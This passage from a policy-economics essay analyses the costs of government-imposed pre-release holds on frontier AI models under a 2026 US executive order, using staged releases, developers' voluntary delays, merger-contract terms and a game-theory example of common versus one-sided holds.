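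Politico reported that OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported the order. OpenAI is the only developer whose position these accounts give without dispute. The evidence that developers resisted comes from unnamed companies that asked for 14 days and from two reports that Musk and Meta deny.

A 90-day hold would still have cost Anthropic far more than a 14-day one. The company's revenue averaged $127 million a day that quarter. On the assumptions behind the middle estimate for a 30-day hold, each day of waiting would have cost about $14 million, or roughly $200 million for 14 days, $430 million for 30 and $1.3 billion for 90.

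A rule that delayed every developer's models equally would cost much less, but a voluntary order that didn't bind Chinese developers couldn't guarantee equal delays.

The draft ruled out mandatory licensing, so any company could have declined to take part. Sacks worried that the system would become mandatory in practice and that later administrations would abuse it. Events in June partly supported his concern. Ten days after Trump signed the final order, the government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, and within two more weeks it asked OpenAI to restrict its next model. But the agencies had not yet designed the order's review process, so stopping the order would not have prevented either intervention.

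Sacks also objected to a proposal from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers. In August he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue driving licences in the US, and predicted that models would have to wait for testing. The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes his side. He also said the FDA takes years to approve a product, although its target for a standard drug review is ten months. His worry about delays is reasonable, since a merger's 30-day waiting period can also turn into a ten-month review.

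### What taking part is worth

LaCasse reports in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that the order Trump signed on 2 June cut the window to 30 days and otherwise nearly matched the draft. The cut may be smaller than it looks, because press accounts described the draft's 90 days as running before public release, whereas the 30 days run before the developer gives the model to trusted partners. If both descriptions are accurate, the public would still wait about 60 days when a developer gives its partners a month of early access.

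Anthropic called the order "an important step", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it "gets the balance right". Praising the order is easy, but a developer that takes part gives up some time selling its model. It presumably expects something in return, such as a lower chance that the government will restrict the model after launch.

If a withdrawal costs $1.1 billion, an upper estimate for the Fable 5 suspension, a $70 million hold would pay for itself by lowering the chance of a withdrawal by about six percentage points. A $750 million hold would have to lower it by 68 points, which seems implausible for any test. A developer that agrees to a hold therefore probably expects it to cost much less than $750 million, though it may instead fear something worse than a nineteen-day suspension or feel unable to refuse.

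### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

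OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, about two weeks after Altman's message. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, say that informal negotiations ended both this restriction and the one on Anthropic within weeks. The waits lasted about 15 and 19 days, closer to the 14 days that companies had wanted in May than to the order's 30. Two cases are too few to show that negotiating works better than following a fixed timetable, but they suggest that the government was willing to settle quickly.

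A staged release costs less than a full hold of the same length because the first customers start paying at once. Five customers supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. At the middle estimate of $25 million a day, a fifteen-day hold would cost Anthropic $375 million, or about $280 million if it could serve those five customers during the wait. The lower figure assumes officials approve the customers who spend the most, but officials may well prefer banks or hospitals that need to fix their security.

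Developers also stage releases without being asked to, so a staged release isn't always a way of coping with a hold. By May Anthropic was already giving Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to a controlled group of companies, and OpenAI was offering businesses and governments early access to strengthen their defences.

### The August framework and ways around it

The agencies completed the framework for the order's reviews by the 1 August deadline. The White House showed it to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to a Semafor report relayed by Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. More than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework.

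The few details available come from three people who spoke to Axios, as summarised by Blaze Media (2026). The reviews cover advanced closed models, whose developers do not release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Open models are exempt. The government tests each model in a secure environment, and for 30 days the developer's own employees face limits on using it.

If the sources are right, that limit on staff access could matter more than the wait, because keeping a model out of research also delays its successor. But "limited" might mean that a small team keeps access, which would slow research without stopping it.

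Developers have several ways to reduce the cost of a hold, and few of them have yet shown up in practice.

| Response | How it reduces the cost | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting earlier | The 30 days run while the developer finishes its own checks | Inference |
| Overlapping government tests with development | The hold adds fewer days once the model is ready | Partly observed, since the government helped test Fable 5 before its launch |
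| Trusted-partner access | Some customers pay during the wait | Observed with GPT-5.6, at the government's request |
| Smaller updates | Each update may fall below the threshold for review | Inference |
| Internal use | The held model helps to build its successor | Inference, and the framework reportedly limits it |
| Open release | The framework reportedly exempts open models | Inference |

The easiest response is probably to submit the model earlier. If a developer plans 20 days of its own checks after training and submits the model on the first day, a 30-day hold delays release by only 10 days. If it submits a nearly finished version 10 days sooner, the hold adds no delay. But the model could change after the government has tested it, and officials might then want to start again.

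Smaller updates are harder to plan because the threshold is classified. Anthropic still kept updating its Mythos and Fable models through the autumn, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), another partisan article. Neither article links this pace to the framework, and developers released frequent updates before it existed. But Google could not have completed four consecutive 30-day holds in about five weeks, so either its reviews overlapped or some of the models had none.

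Open release is the most drastic response. Unlike the licence-and-hire deals, it is a poor substitute for what the rule delays, because customers can run a published model without paying its developer. The exemption for open releases mostly helps developers that already publish their models, which can release up to 30 days sooner than a closed rival.

### Delays that Anthropic and OpenAI chose

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed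 more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, with no end date, until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests. It had limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes these decisions as "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", in a passage that Johnson (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Earlier in the essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he doesn't give an amount.

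A six-week delay is nearly as long as the median lead of 49 days between top models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, a six-week delay now means losing as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then.

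In other respects, delaying pretraining costs less than holding back a finished model. Anthropic can use the idle computing power to serve customers, and it keeps earning revenue from its existing models. Most of the cost comes later, if the next model is released six weeks late while rivals keep to their schedules.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence about the cost. CNN put the company's market value at around $1.3 trillion, so even a $4 billion loss would lower the share price by only 0.3%, which normal daily movements would hide.

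Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to improve later ones, except for safety and security work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for new models with significantly greater capabilities. So Anthropic accepts 14 days on its own but favours at least four times as long if its rivals must wait too. This is probably the clearest sign in the November essays that a developer's cost of waiting depends on whether its competitors also wait. But Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time, so 14 days may not be the most it would accept alone.

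He also proposed letting regulators block releases, and even internal training or use, when they judge the risk unacceptable. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his reason in *AI leaders beg*, a column published on 2 December: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people, and to require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. They also disclosed that pausing the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI gave no figure,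 but complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards.

A threshold rule has no fixed length, since a developer might satisfy it in a week, in a year, or never. Both companies were therefore asking for a rule that could lead to refusal, which the June order does not allow. A company would ask for this only if it thought its own models would probably pass, or was worried enough about the risks, including those from its rivals' models.

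The companies may also expect to hold back some models even without a legal requirement. VandeHei and Allen relay a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. If the executives agree, an official hold on those models would cost the companies very little.

### Who gains from a common rule

Critics suspect that the companies want regulation because it would hurt their competitors more. Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. Karpf (2026) similarly noted in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted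 to slow.

The argument that fixed costs favour large firms is strongest for audits and resident inspectors. A $10 million audit would equal 0.06% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue but a fifth of the yearly revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. The cost of a 30-day wait is roughly proportional to a firm's sales, so it does not favour large firms in the same way, although a start-up may run out of money while it waits.

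A common hold can still help the leader if it begins just after the leader releases a model. Only the rival then has to wait, so a 49-day lead becomes 79 days.

A Korean opinion piece, OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, argues that Amodei published his second essay because Google's Gemini 4 was overtaking Claude. That motive doesn't fit a common hold very well, because holding everyone's next model would have preserved Google's lead if it was already ahead. Anthropic had also delayed its own training while Google's releases continued, an unlikely choice for a company trying to catch up.

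Supporters of regulation also reply that sparing every small developer would leave a risk in place. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that users can download and customise until few safeguards remain. According to Lawfare, Amodei has argued in the past that rules should spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. In September, he acknowledged the accusation of regulatory capture in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

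The disagreement is partly about which models a law would cover. Sacks says Anthropic's lobbyists want it to apply to any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. He argues that a start-up that adapted an open model of that size could face all the rules. If he has described the lobbying accurately, it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's earlier position on small companies. A threshold of 10²⁷ would still cover the leading models and remove most of Sacks's objection, but it would exempt many of the downloadable models that worry safety advocates.

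## Which merger terms could be carried over to a release hold?

An outside date is the easiest merger term to carry over to a release hold, because a government can set a deadline without anyone having to pay. Ticking fees and reverse termination fees are harder to carry over because they move money between two firms that signed an agreement, whereas a hold involves one developer and a government that owes it no payment.

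### A fixed end to the hold

The 30-day limit in the June executive order is closer to the waiting period in US merger law than to an outside date. Firms may close a merger after the waiting period unless an agency sues, and a developer can presumably release its model when a hold expires. An outside date has the opposite effect, because either firm can leave if the date passes without approval, and the deal then fails.

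Outsiders can't tell whether a developer is free on day 31, since the White House has kept the August framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the staged release of GPT-5.6 showed that the government had not defined when the clock starts, what justifies an extension, or what follows when time runs out. She proposes a maximum period, after which release would be the default. To restrict a model for longer, the government would have to name a legal power and state its reasons. Each review would end in one of five ways: approval, approval with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under the named power.

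OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a similar deadline to Congress in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a period fixed by law. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, developers could "deploy without penalty".

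Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that this rule works worst when CAISI has the most models to evaluate. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models at a time, each evaluation takes 30 days, and five developers submit models on the same day. With a 30-day deadline, three models are released untested. With one 30-day extension, only one is released untested, but three developers wait 60 days. Instead of automatic release, Khan prefers a time-limited extension or enough funding for CAISI to keep up.

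Merger agreements have useful wording for both problems. Vintage and Rent-A-Center could extend their outside date at most twice, and only if an antitrust or other legal obstacle remained. A hold could likewise allow one extension of fixed length, for reasons listed in advance. It is easy to accept an unfinished test of a serious flaw as a reason, but harder to accept a backlog, because an agency that can always cite overwork has less reason to hire.

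The time limit on a hold also needs a clear starting point. In a merger, the final 30-day wait begins only when the firms have substantially complied with the second request. For a hold, the time limit could begin when the developer gives the government working access to the finished model. Otherwise a developer could hand over access slowly and let the deadline pass.

Even a well-drafted end date would not prevent a restriction under another law, such as the export controls the government used against Fable 5.

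### Who would pay for lateness

If the government had to pay a ticking fee that matched a developer's losses, the fee would quickly exceed the testing budget. The middle estimate of losses from a hold on one Anthropic model is $25 million a day. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Khan, so four days of delay would use up a year's funding. An agency that had to pay the fee itself would be tempted to approve models quickly without examining them properly. If the Treasury paid instead, the fee would put no pressure on the agency, and taxpayers would be compensating a developer for a safety test.

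Spending the same money on testers makes more sense. Doubling CAISI's budget would cost less than a five-day delay to one Anthropic model, although Khan thinks the main shortage is of experts, whom AI companies can pay more than the government can.

A fee paid by the developer would be odd, since the developer already bears the cost of waiting. It might make sense if the developer caused the overrun, just as Thermo Fisher's ticking fee stopped while the seller was causing the delay. The penalties in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would rise with global revenue and repeated violations, are for breaking the rules, not for lateness.

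Neither OpenAI's deadline clause nor De Mooy's time limit includes payment for overrun. Under both, the developer bears the cost of delay until the deadline and can then release. Most merger agreements require no payment for lateness either.

Compensating companies for an extension is more plausible if the compensation isn't money. De Mooy suggests that the government let companies announce that their models completed the review. Lisa Falzone, president of a security company, says in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* that this could become a "meaningful trust signal" for business customers. The government could also promise not to withdraw the model later without new evidence. At the upper estimate for Fable 5, removing a 10% risk of withdrawal would be worth $110 million, about what four days' delay would cost at the middle estimate.

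### If the government blocks a release

A reverse termination fee applies when regulators refuse approval, which the June order does not allow them to do, though that could change. Anthropic wants the government to have legal authority to block dangerous models. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide from late November, describes bipartisan bills that would require evaluation before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none has become law.

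Under a term like a reverse termination fee, a developer might agree in advance to compensate customers who had planned around a blocked model. Tam advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers, though for safety and reporting duties rather than compensation. Most customers would have little bargaining power, because they pay by use and have no long-term contract. But a bank that had rebuilt its software around a promised model might get a credit or the right to end its contract early.

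A release hold would also affect compute suppliers, because a developer that could not sell its model might want to cancel the computing power it had ordered. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists commitments of up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, running into 2029, and at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years. It mentions no clause that reduces them if a government blocks a model, though a news summary could easily leave one out. The closest known term is the 90 days' notice for ending the SpaceX contract, which would cost Anthropic about $9.3 billion at $3.1 billion a month. This is rather like a termination fee, except that Anthropic would get three months of computing power for its money and could leave for any reason.

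Investors get a warning about government action, but no fee if it happens. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the June withdrawal and says similar actions could happen again. Private investors could ask for stronger protection, such as paying part of their investment only after a model is released. None of these sources reports such a term, or any contract that requires a fee when a government blocks a release, but some may exist because most commercial contracts are private.

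### Where the comparison fails

The most basic difference is that a merger has a seller, with a reason to demand payment for waiting and the bargaining power to get it. When a government holds back a model, most of the loss falls on the developer. Customers go without something they didn't have before, and rivals may gain. No one is in the target's position, so there is no negotiated price that outsiders could use to estimate the cost of delay.

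Merging firms also have to operate separately until they close, so the buyer gets almost none of the merger's benefits during the wait. But a developer may be able to use a held model to write code and train its successor. In this respect, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one resembles a merger's interim period more than a release hold does. Freedom Bunker adds that a qualified agency could extend that wait.

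An acquisition target can also keep its value for much longer than an AI model keeps its lead. TEGNA reported record revenue while its sale to Standard General was pending. The median lead among AI models lasts seven weeks, so a twelve-month outside date would outlast seven such leads in a row. The cost of a month's delay therefore depends heavily on when a developer's rivals release, whereas a ticking fee accrues at the same daily rate within a period.

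Merger contracts also reflect only private costs. If Anthropic loses $750 million because customers take their work to OpenAI, OpenAI gains much of that revenue, and the public loses only what the better model would have added. The contracts also leave out the benefit of the review. A 1% chance of preventing $75 billion in damage would be worth $750 million, but merger terms can't be used to estimate either the probability or the damage.

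People who think the danger is much greater would give the developer's loss almost no weight. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would impose one.

### A rate applied to the wrong thing

The fee TEGNA negotiated was 0.21% of the purchase price a month at first and 0.42% by the fourteenth month. At those rates, the fee for a developer worth $1.3 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in early December, would be $2.7 billion to $5.4 billion a month, about four to seven times the middle estimate for a 30-day hold.

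The calculation treats the hold as if it delayed the whole company. TEGNA's fee was roughly interest on the price of a whole company, but a hold covers one model. Anthropic keeps selling its other models during the hold, and its shareholders can sell their shares on any trading day.

Choosing a smaller base doesn't fix the method, because the cost of a hold depends on whether the next model is also delayed, and no merger rate reflects that. Take the earlier example of a model whose extra revenue climbs to $20 million a day over its first 60 days and stays there until day 180, for a total of $3 billion. At TEGNA's rates, a month's delay to that model costs $6 million to $13 million. This is about right if every later model also slips by a month, because the developer then loses only interest. But if the next model arrives on its original date, the developer loses 30 days of revenue at the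 $20 million peak, and the hold costs $600 million, roughly 50 to 100 times as much.

### One firm held, or both

The cost also depends on whether competitors have to wait. Suppose A and B are the only two developers, and whichever has the better released model earns an extra $10 million a day. B has the better model when A finishes a new one on day 0. B finishes its next model on day 49, and A finishes another on day 98. With no holds, each firm has the better model for 49 of the 98 days.

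A 30-day hold on A alone leaves A in front for only 19 days, so A loses $300 million and B gains the same amount. If both must hold every model for 30 days, each release moves back 30 days and the order stays the same.

Now suppose that each hold also reduces the risk of an accident that would hurt both firms, and that this is worth $200 million to each of them. The net gains are then:

| Who holds its model | A's days in front | B's days in front | Net gain to A | Net gain to B |
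|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 19 | 79 | −$100 million | $500 million |
| Only B | 79 | 19 | $500 million | −$100 million |
| Both | 49 | 49 | $400 million | $400 million |

Each firm is $100 million better off if it doesn't hold its model, whatever the other does. Without a rule, neither would hold, although both would gain $400 million if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a binding rule solves it because neither firm can end up holding alone. The example leaves out the revenue that both firms would receive a month later. Customers would also get every new model a month later.

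Merger terms reflect only one-sided delay, because the merging firms' competitors carry on as usual during the review. Even an accurate monthly cost taken from a merger would therefore be little help in estimating the cost of a hold that bound every developer.

Anthropic has acted partly as the example predicts. Mowshowitz reads its October prospectus to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Yet within five weeks Anthropic announced that it had, on its own, delayed its next model. Amodei argues that careful behaviour attracts recruits, and that rivals copy it once they start losing candidates over it. In the example, A would hold its model alone only if that influence were worth more than $100 million to A.

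But he doesn't rely on imitation to bring every company along. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

### Developers outside the rule

A US rule would not bind developers in China, and the August framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. InfoCom reports that President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China could catch up. If some developers are exempt, a common hold becomes one-sided again, and all the American closed-model companies are in firm A's position.

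How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. Amodei says that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. A 30-day release hold would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of a lead that size. This loss would occur only once, because a standing rule would delay every American model by the same 30 days, so the gap would not keep shrinking.

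A wait before using new models in research is more dangerous because the delays can add up. Suppose a developer makes two major advances a year and each must wait 60 days. If research stopped completely during the waits, the developer would lose 120 days a year, and would lose a six-month lead in eighteen months. In practice, research would continue with older models, so the loss would be smaller, but it would still grow with each generation.

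Amodei's main reply is to slow China as well. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, and stop rivals training their models on American ones. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked Congress to pass three bills to tighten controls on chips and equipment. The argument is reasonable but depends on the controls working, and The National also reports fears that Nvidia's most advanced chips had already reached Beijing.

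An agreement with China would address the problem more directly. Amodei included one in his September plan, and the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes using limits on trade to help secure one. The two governments have so far agreed to talk and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, which is far less than a shared waiting period.

The US government could reverse the exemption for open-weight models from American developers. De Mooy would consider how a model is released, including open release, when deciding which models need review. Khan points out that incident-reporting rules don't fit open models, because a developer can't see what happens to a model after publishing it. That is a reason to review such models before release, when the developer can still hold them back. A US review requirement could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a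 model that Americans can download the same day.
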